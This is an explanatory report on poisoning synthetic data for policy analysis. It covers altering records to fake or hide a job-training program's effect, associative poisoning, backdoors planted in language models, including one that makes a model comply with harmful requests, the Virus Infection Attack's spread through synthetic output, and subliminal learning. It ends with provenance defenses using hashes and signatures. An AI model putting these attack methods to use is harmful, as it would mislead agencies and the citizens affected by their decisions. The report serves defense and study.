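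The lottery in the invented program protects against this, because every applicant had the same 50% chance of training, so no record gets a weight above 2. Many real evaluations have no lottery. Even so, a few odd records might not survive synthesis, since generators tend to smooth over isolated cases. The generator for the tax file, for instance, drew its values from groups of at least 50 people. Kim's analysis did not involve a generator, so it is unknown whether such an attack would survive one.

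An attacker can also mislead an analysis by withholding chosen values, as *Deception by Omission* (2023) describes. This helps him when the agency would notice alterations, because missing data are so common. Suppose a program trained 3,000 people and 60% of them found work, the same rate as among the untrained. If a clerk withholds the outcomes of 429 jobless trainees, 70% of the remaining trainees have work and the program appears to raise employment by 10 percentage points. Those 429 are about 14% of the trainees, a share that many follow-up surveys fail to reach for innocent reasons. A generator trained only on complete records would reproduce the false effect.

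### Associative poisoning

Few attackers could alter 10% of a government file unnoticed, and changing many records in the same direction also shifts the totals. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two characteristics occur together without changing the total number of cases with each one.

Take two yes-or-no variables, and let a, b, c and d be the shares of records in the four cells of their table. The attacker adds a small amount ε to two diagonal cells and subtracts it from the other two:

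| | Second variable: no | Second variable: yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First variable: no | a + ε | b − ε | a + b |
| First variable: yes | c − ε | d + ε | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | 1 |

In every row and column, one cell gains ε and the other loses it, so the totals stay the same. The attacker can also make ε negative, which weakens a positive relationship. The only limit is that no cell can fall below zero.

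Mohus and colleagues measure the relationship mainly with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the variables are unrelated:

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

After the attack, the top of this fraction becomes (a + ε)(d + ε) − (b − ε)(c − ε), which simplifies to ad − bc + ε because the four shares add up to 1. The bottom contains only totals, which stay the same. The change in the correlation is therefore proportional to ε, and the attacker can remove the correlation by choosing ε = bc − ad.

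In the invented program from the earlier sections, the shares are 0.25 for untrained and jobless, 0.25 for untrained and employed, 0.20 for trained and jobless, and 0.30 for trained and employed. The formula gives ε = 0.25 × 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.30 = −0.025, or 250 records in each group. These are the 500 changes that eliminated the program's effect in the first section.

In a real file, a careless attacker might also disturb relationships with other columns. If most of the trainees whose outcomes he changed were young, for example, the relationship between age and employment would shift. Mohus and colleagues prove that an attacker can avoid this by making balanced changes within groups of people who are alike in every other variable. They did not test this version of the attack because the groups quickly become too small. Ten other yes-or-no variables create 1,024 possible groups, so a file of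 10,000 people has fewer than ten per group on average.

Their argument that checking every pair of variables takes too much computation for a defender may hold for images, whose features nobody has listed, but it does not hold for most government tables. A file with 30 columns has only 435 pairs, which a computer can tabulate in seconds. However, the tests that would expose the change also need a trustworthy source to compare the tables with.

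### What the image experiments found

The proof concerns the training data, so experiments are needed to show whether a generator copies the altered relationship. Mohus and colleagues tested this with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "male" and "high cheekbones", and Recipe1M, a collection of food photographs with lists of ingredients. They replaced some training images with others that had the desired combination of features, rather than editing the pictures. They trained ten generators on clean data and ten on poisoned data for each attack, then used classifiers to identify the features in the generated images.

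The table gives the average MCC in the generated images. D-GAN is a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks in competition with each other. DDPM-IP is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step.

| Features | Generator | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | D-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones, male | D-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
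| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | D-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | D-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

All six differences are statistically significant and in the direction the attacker wanted. The shifts range from 0.58 for cheekbones to 0.03 for olive oil and eggs. The diffusion model did not train properly on the food photographs, so there are no results for that combination.

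The largest effects may have required poisoning much of the training data. In the worked example for cheekbones, Mohus and colleagues replaced 70,170 of 121,599 training images (58%), and few attackers could replace that share of a government file. They also tested smaller amounts with the mouth and lipstick pair on D-GAN. The shift was statistically significant when the attacker controlled 10% of the data (p = 0.019) but not at 5% (p = 0.08). They compared only ten clean models with ten poisoned ones at each level, so the 5% result does not show that an attack of that size fails.

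The evidence that the attack goes unnoticed in the output is weaker than the proof that it does in the training data. None of the six attacks significantly changed how often the target features appeared. However, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51% across the 20 D-GAN models, while about 45% of the training images had them. When models differ that much by chance, comparing ten models with ten others would miss a fairly large shift. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score for image quality, differed significantly in three of the six cases, with the poisoned models scoring worse in two and better in one.

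Much of the data used in a tax or benefit model consists of amounts rather than yes-or-no answers. The attack corrupts amounts by swapping values between records. If records i and j swap their values of Y, the average and spread of Y stay the same, but the covariance between X and Y changes by (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)(Yⱼ − Yᵢ)/n, where n is the number of records.

Mohus and colleagues tried this on the average amounts of red, green and blue in the photographs. Only one of six attacks significantly changed the correlation in D-GAN's output. On the diffusion model, two attempts to weaken a relationship succeeded, but an attempt to strengthen the relationship between green and blue weakened it and raised the average level of both colors. There is therefore less evidence that associative poisoning works on incomes or benefit payments than on categories such as employment.

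### A useless program that appears to work

In the invented example from the earlier sections, an opponent wanted to hide that a program worked. Suppose instead that the program is useless and someone wants to save it. This new example, also invented, again has 10,000 people, but only 3,000 received training, and 60% of both the trained and untrained groups have jobs. Someone with access to the source data changes the records of 300 jobless trainees to employed and 300 employed people in the untrained group to jobless.

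| Invented data | People | Employed before | Employed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3,000 | 1,800 (60%) | 2,100 (70%) |
| Not trained | 7,000 | 4,200 (60%) | 3,900 (55.7%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

Total employment is still 6,000 and the number of trainees is still 3,000, but the program now seems to raise the trainees' employment rate by 14.3 percentage points. If training costs $2,000 a person, the ministry has spent $6 million on a program that appears to have created about 429 jobs, at $14,000 each, but actually created none.

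The usual test of statistical significance would make matters worse because it assumes that the records are true. The standard error of the estimate is about 1.1 points, and the false effect is 13 times as large, so an analyst would correctly conclude that chance could not have produced it.

The changes in the untrained group hide the attack and also increase the estimated effect. If the attacker had altered only the 300 trainees' records, total employment would have risen to 6,300 and the effect would have been 10 points. Offsetting that rise in the untrained group added another 4.3 points, because it lowered the employment rate to which the analyst compares the trainees.

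For a program that covers a share s of the people in the file, associative poisoning changes the estimated effect by

ε / [s(1 − s)]

Here that is 0.03 / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.143. Smaller programs require fewer false records to produce the same effect. If only 500 of the 10,000 people had received training, changing 68 records in each group would produce the same 14.3 points. That is 136 altered records, or 1.4% of the file, compared with 600 (6%) in the larger program. Small pilot programs, which governments often evaluate before expanding them, are especially vulnerable when their records are part of a large file.

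### Whether a tabular generator would copy the false effect

The example assumes that the generator reproduces the altered table. The simplest generator in the first section would almost certainly do so. It would learn that 30% of people had training, and that 70% of them had work, compared with 55.7% of the others. Each synthetic file of 10,000 rows would then show an effect within one or two percentage points of 14.3. A generator that draws employment with a decision tree, as the tax project's software does for its variables, should also copy the effect if the tree splits people by training. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) describes another common type, the Gaussian copula, which reproduces the correlations between pairs of columns. An attack that changes such a correlation therefore targets what the copula is designed to reproduce.

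Neural-network generators are harder to predict because they often distort effects even without an attack. In *Beyond Distributional Fidelity*, Tao, He and colleagues (2026) trained several of them on data with a known treatment effect and checked whether the synthetic data preserved it. In a simulation with random assignment and 2,000 training records, CTGAN distorted the effect severely and TVAE distorted it less. TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tables, came closest but still shifted the estimate in a consistent direction. CTGAN and TVAE are two of the three generators that Liu and colleagues attacked.

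Their results on realistic data show that a generator can match single variables closely and still misestimate a program's effect. One file combined the real characteristics of 747 children, some of whom had taken part in an early-childhood program, with simulated test scores. CTGAN reproduced the share of children in the program to within about 1.5 percentage points, as closely as a newer diffusion-based generator called TabSyn. But CTGAN's error in the estimated effect was 3.93 points on the outcome scale, about 90 times TabSyn's 0.04. In a second file, of 19,408 patients from a trial of aspirin after a stroke, the average error ranged from 0.5 percentage points for TabSyn to 1.2 for CTGAN.

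*Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) offers an explanation. Generators are trained, and usually tested, on how accurately they predict each person's outcome under the treatment they received. An effect estimate depends on the difference in outcomes between treatments, which can be small compared with other influences on the outcome. A generator can therefore predict outcomes accurately and still get this difference wrong.

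Tao and colleagues add a theoretical result similar to the formula for small programs. If only a share s of people receive a treatment (the paper writes this share as ε), two datasets can differ by no more than s in overall distribution and still imply completely different treatment effects. With 1% of people in a program, a synthetic file could pass a very strict test of overall similarity and still produce an entirely wrong estimate of the program's effect.

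An inaccurate generator is unreliable for an attacker because it may shrink the false effect or add its own error in either direction. The errors of about one point in the stroke data are small compared with 14.3 points, which suggests that a good generator with a large file would pass on most of the false effect. The errors on the 747 children suggest that CTGAN with a small file might not. Neither test involved poisoned records.

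Improving the generator does not protect against poisoning and may make it more harmful. Tao and colleagues changed TabDDPM's training to penalize any difference between the effects in the source and synthetic data. This reduced the average error by 30% for the children and 24% for the stroke patients. An agency has good reason to want that improvement, but the penalty treats the source as correct. If someone has altered the source, the penalty will push the generator to preserve the false effect.

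In the image experiments, Mohus and colleagues found that the shift was often smaller in the generated images than in the training images. If they replaced as many images for the cheekbones experiment as in their worked example, the correlation in the training data rose from −0.24 to about 0.94. In that case, D-GAN's output showed about half of that shift and the diffusion model's about a fifth. If a tabular generator lost as much, the useless program would still appear to add about 7 points or 3 points instead of 14, and the apparent cost per job would be $28,000 or $70,000. A tabular generator might lose less, though this is a guess. A table has a separate column for each variable, while the two features in the image experiments are only a small part of the thousands of pixels an image generator has to learn.

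There seems to be no published test of associative poisoning on a tabular generator. Mohus and colleagues leave tabular data to future work. The attacks covered in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, a survey by Cormode, Ullah and colleagues (2025), are attempts to recover private information about the people in the source data. An agency could test its own generator at little cost by planting a false effect of known size in a copy of its records, training the generator on the copy several times, and measuring how much of the effect appears in the synthetic data.

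## Corrupting the models that write synthetic data

An agency that trains its own generator on a table can examine the records the generator learned from, but it usually can't examine the training data of a language model from an outside developer. The agency may ask such a model to write case descriptions, label interview transcripts as "found work" or "did not find work", or answer survey questions in the role of a citizen. If someone has poisoned the model, the defect can reach a downstream model only through this output. The risk therefore depends on how easily an attacker can corrupt the language model and how much of its output carries the corruption. Nearly all of the evidence comes from general language-model training, so any conclusion about policy data is an inference.

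### How much poison a language model needs

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they train it on example conversations and on judgments about which answers people prefer, so that it behaves like an assistant. Researchers used to describe poisoning in pretraining as a share of the text. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could plant.

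Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training text that is poisoned. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. In total they trained 72 models, three for each of 24 combinations of settings.

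The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured its effect using perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but the attack did not work with 100.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the smaller share of poisoned text.

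Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized set of examples. They planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack succeeded. An agency that fine-tunes a model on examples from contractors therefore may not be able to dilute bad examples by adding more clean ones.

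News reports tend to leave out the result's limits. In its announcement, Anthropic restricted the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Gibberish would also be easy to spot in a file of synthetic data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. But later training does not always remove a planted behavior. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an attack on a 3-billion-parameter model still succeeded more than 50% of the time after the model was trained on 10,000 examples of preferred and rejected reasoning, and that training also made the model worse at its ordinary work.

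### Changing what a model favors

An opponent of a policy would have more use for a biased model than for one that writes gibberish. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether comments on ordinary websites could introduce such a bias. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They then simulated the attack on stored copies, without posting anything on live sites. About 72% of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

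0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The estimate is based on one set of published filters, and large developers may use stricter ones.

To test the effect of such comments, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included short passages favoring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the results for the largest model, averaged over three pairs of companies.

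| Share of pretraining text poisoned | Favored the promoted company after pretraining | After training on example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Pretraining produced a clear bias, but training the models to act as assistants removed most of it. The remaining bias was 2 to 3 percentage points, small enough that chance may explain part of it. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, the much larger models that agencies use would keep little of the bias, but nobody has shown that the trend continues.

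The attack would also take more work than the figure of 250 documents suggests. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, close to the amount in the study by Souly and colleagues. A comment as long as those Graf and colleagues used has perhaps 50 tokens. By this rough estimate, the attacker would need about 10,000 surviving comments and, at one comment per page, nearly 8 million attempts.

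They also found that having a model rewrite web pages before training on them, as some developers do, removed gibberish but left about two-thirds of the planted claims about beliefs in the text. Rewriting is thus least effective against the kind of content that could distort a policy estimate.

### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

Corrupting a model that writes synthetic data affects later models only if the defect carries over through that data. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, using a setup with two developers. The first trains a model on poisoned data. The second sends that model a large set of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker can alter part of the first developer's data but cannot influence the questions.

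The team fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of which were poisoned. In three scenarios the attacker planted a statement: a hostile opinion of Donald Trump, a false value for the mathematical constant *e*, or the claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. In the other three the attacker planted a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests, reply negatively or refuse to help. The team tried five existing methods of planting each backdoor.

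Many of these attacks worked well on the model itself. The attack using a false value of *e*, for example, succeeded 84% or 100% of the time, depending on the method. But the infection rate, the share of synthetic output that contained the attacker's content, was between zero and 1.10% for every ordinary attack. Liang and colleagues describe it as below 0.1%, though several values in their tables are higher.

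They explain this by how rarely people ask about the poisoned subjects. In three public collections totaling more than 4.3 million questions, the shares related to those subjects ranged from 0.00% to 0.24%. An opinion about a politician planted in a model will rarely appear in its answers if almost nobody asks about him. The one infection rate of 1.10% is higher than any of these shares, so the poisoning probably had a slight effect on answers about other subjects too.

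According to Liang and colleagues, an attacker could not overcome this by planting more of the same poison. Even at a poisoning rate of 40%, few of the questions put to the model would bring out the poison, as long as the questions range widely.

### The Virus Infection Attack

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that places the attacker's content inside answers to unrelated questions, so that the model learns to mention it almost anywhere. They modeled it on how computer viruses spread and named it the Virus Infection Attack.

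The experiments covered seven versions of the attack for each of the three planted statements, or 21 combinations in all. In 17 of these, between 14% and 88% of the synthetic output contained the planted statement. In the other four, 1.3% or less did. The attacker had altered only 2% of the training data, so in most combinations the synthetic data was far more contaminated than the training data.

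The next table shows the backdoor results, averaged over the five planting methods. In the mixed version, half of the poisoned examples are ordinary and half use the new attack.

| Planted behavior | Measure | Ordinary attack | Virus Infection Attack | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | Success on first model | 86% | 89% | 83% |
| | Infected output | 0.04% | 54% | 44% |
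| Replies negatively | Success on first model | 84% | 48% | 94% |
| | Infected output | 0.18% | 60% | 64% |
| Refuses to help | Success on first model | 90% | 46% | 93% |
| | Infected output | 0.13% | 54% | 61% |

For two of the three behaviors, making the attack spread cut its success on the first model by almost half. The mixed version avoided this drop, but Liang and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee high success on the downstream model.

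A high infection rate also overstates how much false content a downstream model would learn. One synthetic sample is a letter to a real estate agent about gardens, with a remark in the middle that people think badly of Trump. In others, the model gives *e* as 3.14 and adds that this is actually the value of π. The infection rate counts the planted phrase whether or not the rest of the answer contradicts it. A person who read a few dozen such answers would probably notice the intrusions, but agencies that generate thousands of answers may not read any. A filter that looks for sudden jumps in perplexity catches many of the crude insertions but misses most of the better disguised ones.

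Liang and colleagues report that the attack worked about as well on downstream models as on the first. When they trained five generations of models, each on the output of the one before, ordinary attacks faded after the first generation while theirs kept working. They present these results only as graphs and repeated few of their experiments. They drew the questions from the same collections as the training examples, which helps the attacker, since an agency's questions would resemble those examples less.

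In policy work, the attack seems most relevant to long synthetic passages, such as case notes or public comments. A survey answer of "agree" or a row of numbers has no room for an unrelated sentence. Nobody appears to have tested the attack on such short answers or numerical data.

### When every question is about one policy

The protection that Liang and colleagues found depends on asking varied questions, and the questions in policy work often vary very little. An agency studying a pension reform may ask a model thousands of questions, all about pensions. The argument that follows is an inference from their results, and no experiment has tested it on policy data.

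If a share q of the questions are about the poisoned subject, and the poison affects a share s of the answers to those questions, then the infection rate is about q × s.

| Questions on the poisoned subject (q) | Poison takes effect (s) | Infection rate (q × s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | 80% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% |
| 60% | 3% | 1.8% |

Suppose the ministry in the invented job-training program orders 10,000 synthetic case notes. If it asks general questions, 19 notes would be infected. If 60% of its requests concern the program, 4,800 would be. The attacker only needs an ordinary attack on a subject that the agency later asks about. Pensions, immigration and carbon taxes will be policy subjects for years, so an attacker could choose one well before a study begins.

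The last row shows how much depends on s. Success rates near 80% come from experiments in which the attacker controlled 2% of a small fine-tuning set. Someone who can only post on the web controls far less. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, this smaller influence shifted which company the largest model favored by about 3 points, measured after the model had learned to act as an assistant. That shift is a different quantity from s, but it gives a sense of scale. Concentrating the questions on one subject removes the protection that dilution provides, but a large model is still difficult to corrupt on a widely discussed subject.

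Even a weak effect can matter if all the errors are in the same direction. For example, the ministry might have a language model read follow-up letters from the 10,000 applicants and label each applicant as working or not working. The letters from trainees mention the program, and the poison sometimes makes the model label a working trainee as jobless. If this happens to 4% of the 3,000 trainees who have work, 120 labels are wrong, or 1.2% of the total. The program's estimated effect falls from 10 percentage points to 7.6, below the 8 points that the ministry requires for renewal.

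The closest experimental evidence comes from De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. They studied distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teachers were six versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had given backdoors. The triggers worked in 10% to 93% of test cases on the teachers, but in less than 6% on the students after distillation with a standard set of questions. Only about 1% of those questions contained the trigger words, so the students had very few examples of the backdoor to learn from.

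De Muri and colleagues then planted backdoors with triggers made of more common words. The attack success rate on the student models rose to as much as 60%. In a controlled test, the backdoor passed to the student more strongly as they increased the share of questions containing at least one of the trigger words.

This supports the argument but does not show how large the effect would be. The trigger words are only a loose stand-in for a policy subject. The students also learned from the probability that the teacher assigned to every possible next word, and these probabilities contain much more information than the finished text. A backdoor is harder to pass on to an agency that receives only text or labels. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) examines a related route, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher guides it. The paper assumes that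 an attacker publishes a backdoored teacher on a model-sharing site, where users would struggle to check it for hidden behavior.

### Subliminal learning

In the attacks so far, someone who knew what to look for could find the poison in the text or the questions. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning.

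*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning, although the lists contained only numbers.

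*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers acquires a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals. To test this, the researchers artificially added the shift to a teacher, and the resulting student named cats about 20 times as often as the original model. When they removed the shift during data generation, the effect did not occur.

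This account fits the main condition for the effect, which researchers observe most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same base model. The same shift would change behavior differently in a model with a different history. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model from the Qwen family. Other researchers later found it in one from Google's Gemma family.

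Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model with less computation by training a small set of added numbers while the original ones stay fixed. The steering experiments found the effect under several LoRA settings, but they do not show whether it would occur without LoRA. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that a trait passes less strongly when the teacher acquired it through fine-tuning than through an instruction. That would make an attack harder, because a poisoned model has the trait built in and the agency writes the instructions. The same paper followed traits through several rounds of training and found that those that reached the first student faded only slowly afterward.

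The effect is hard to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student model may pick up a trait related to its teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. In a hypothetical case, a teacher hostile to job training might produce a student hostile to public spending in general, and a test with questions only about job training could miss it.

Subliminal learning should not be a concern for most policy estimates. A regression or a tax calculator shares no base model with the language model that wrote its data, so the shift would not transfer to it. An agency faces the risk if it has a language model write training text and then fine-tunes another copy of the same model on it, which is convenient. Fine-tuning a model from a different family could lower the risk. The experiments mostly used harmless preferences, such as animals and colors,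 though *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have also passed on backdoors this way. Whether a view about a tax or a benefit would pass as easily is an open question.

### Image generators

Image generators can also contain backdoors, which make them draw something the user did not ask for when the request contains a certain word. This could affect policy where agencies train models on artificial aerial photographs, for example to count damaged houses after a flood. If a generator drew intact roofs whenever a request named one region, a model trained on its pictures might undercount the damage there, and the region would receive too little aid. The concentration argument would apply here too, since the agency might request thousands of pictures of that region. There is little evidence on whether such a backdoor would reach the downstream model. Liang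 and colleagues tested only language models. De Muri and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which backdoors passed from one image model to another because their triggers were common visual patterns, but those models classified pictures rather than generating them. Mohus and colleagues did poison image generators, but without a trigger.

### Simulated respondents

Simulated respondents are an extreme case of concentrated questions, because every question in a survey on one policy concerns that policy. In this practice, called silicon sampling, a researcher describes each respondent to the language model by traits such as age, sex, income and party. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) says the method is appealing for policy questions because ordinary polls are slow, expensive and less accurate than they used to be. Researchers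 have applied it to US political surveys and, in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), to a nationally representative survey in Singapore. They have also used it in economic experiments and in simulations of how people interact.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reviews research on the method's accuracy. An early study found that models could reproduce the overall patterns in US political surveys when the descriptions included demographic details. Later studies found that the simulated answers misrepresented how much people differ, both in the whole population and within groups, and that a model's answers are closer to the opinions of some groups than of others. A study in Singapore found the method more accurate for people described as young, male, Chinese and Christian. Accuracy also varies by policy topic, so a good match on health care does not guarantee one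 on taxes.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated publics with the respondents in three US political surveys. The simulated publics were more polarized by party, and members of the same party varied less in their answers. Adding random noise to the answers did not solve this. Giving each simulated person stable individual leanings helped, but the paper concludes that a simulated public still cannot replace a survey for drawing conclusions about real people.

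Suppose two parties are equally large, and 70% of one and 40% of the other support a reform, so total support is 55%. If a model exaggerates the division and puts support at 90% and 20%, the total is still 55%, but the gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 70. As with the altered employment records, checking the total would not reveal the error. An agency analyst who used the file to predict which voters would accept a compromise would be badly wrong, even though nobody had attacked the model.

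These weaknesses also give a sponsor ways to steer the result. *When Synthetic Users Fail* cites evidence that models change their survey answers when someone reorders or relabels the options. Careful wording of the instructions can sometimes make the answers more representative, and a dishonest sponsor could presumably word them to make the answers less so. The sponsor could also choose another model, since models differ in whose opinions they resemble.

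Suppose, for illustration, that reasonable choices of wording, answer order and model shift the measured support for extending the invented training program with a standard deviation of 4 points. A sponsor who tries 20 combinations and publishes the most favorable one would overstate support by about 7.5 points on average. Simulating more people would not correct this. With 10,000 simulated respondents, the usual margin of error is about 1 point, but that covers only random variation among the answers, not the choice of wording and model.

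Poisoning the model could also shift the answers, and an honest agency would then unknowingly publish biased results. A planted bias that moved support by about 3 points, the amount that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model, would have less than half the effect of the sponsor's selection among 20 combinations. A sponsor who controls the simulation therefore has little reason to poison the model. Poisoning makes more sense for an outsider, who cannot choose the questions or the model and has to corrupt the model before the agency uses it.

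## Recording and verifying where the data came from

A provider might lower a rate in the generator's settings, or a sponsor might have 20 synthetic files drawn and publish the best one. Both depend on nobody being able to reconstruct what they did. An agency can make that reconstruction possible by keeping *provenance*, a verifiable record of where the data came from and what people and programs did to them. Advice on how to do this comes mainly from security agencies and standards bodies, and little of it was written for synthetic data. There seem to be no published trials of provenance as a defense against poisoning in a policy pipeline, so the case for it rests on how the cryptography works.

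### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. The hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has the original hash of the invented job-training file can therefore check whether any of its 10,000 records have changed, though not which ones.

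Harmless changes, such as sorting the rows differently or saving 60 as 60.0, also alter the hash, so the agency has to settle the format and row order before computing it.

A hash alone reveals accidental changes to a file, but an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the hash listed beside it. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The signer has two linked keys, one private and one public. A program uses the private key and the file's hash to make the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the file, but only someone with the private key can make a valid signature. A certificate authority, an organization that verifies identities, confirms that the public key belongs to the signer.

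A published hash can reveal confidential data. A record that shows only whether someone was trained and employed has four possible values, so an outsider could hash all four and see which one matches. The agency should hash the whole file instead of single rows, and add a long secret number to the file first if the hash will be public.

### The steps, from source data to training

1. The owner exports the source data in a fixed format and computes the hash. Nobody edits that copy again.
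2. The owner signs the hash and the date.
3. Whoever cleans or recodes the data records the script and the hashes before and after, and signs the step.
4. The provider records the generator's code, software versions and settings, along with the random seed, the number that determines all the random draws.
5. The provider signs the hash of the synthetic file together with the hashes of everything that went into it.
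6. The recipient recomputes the hashes and checks the signatures before training, and stops if any of them fails.

These entries form a manifest. The one below is invented, and its hashes are shortened.

| Entry | Job-training file (invented) |
|---|---|
| Title | Synthetic job-training applicants, version 1 |
| Source data | Applicant database, export of March 2; 10,140 rows; hash 7c1e…a904; signature of the records office |
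| Transformation | Script 1.2 merged 140 repeat applications; input 7c1e…a904; output 10,000 rows, hash d35b…0f62; signature of the data team, March 4 |
| Generator | Code version 2.0, hash 48af…b7d1; list of software versions attached |
| Settings | Learned from d35b…0f62: 50% trained; 60% of the trained employed; 50% of the others employed; signature of the provider, March 5 |
| Random seed | Chosen and kept by the audit office, March 6; hash e0c9…53b8 |
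| Output | 10,000 rows; columns synth_trained and synth_employed; hash 91d4…6ea7; signature of the provider, March 6 |

The hashes link the entries. The generator learned from the file with the hash d35b…0f62, the file the data team signed. If someone had given the generator a different file with 10,000 rows, the hashes would not match.

The audit office chooses the seed so that a sponsor cannot try many and keep the best. It chooses the seed after the provider has signed the code and settings, so the provider cannot adjust them to suit it. If the provider asks for a second seed, the request goes into the record.

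Most of the descriptive entries follow the UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* (2024). Under this standard, producers should put "synthetic" in the title, cite the source data, describe the technique and its known limitations, name the software version, say where the code is and give the random seed. They should also begin every variable name with "synth_", so that a column is still labelled as synthetic if someone copies it into another file. The standard does not call for hashes or signatures, so a recipient can read the producer's account of how the file was made but cannot verify it.

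If someone later trains another generator on this file, the new manifest should include the old output hash. Johansson, Bright and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research*, recommend recording both where synthetic data came from and how people used it to generate more. They worry that long chains of synthetic data distort the original distributions, as in model collapse.

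### The security agencies' advice

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, published as NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), that covers much of the procedure above. It tells organizations to sign the original data and to have each person who revises the data sign the revision, using methods that can withstand future quantum computers. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists federal agencies, which include the statistical agencies, among the guidance's intended readers.

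It also recommends a signed, append-only ledger of all changes. Each entry in such a ledger typically contains the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. An office that held the only copy and all the keys could still rebuild the whole ledger, which is a reason to deposit the latest hash with an outside body. Whenever a training run opens the database, the system should check the database's certificate. The NSA and its partners advise stopping the training and auditing the entire database if the check fails.

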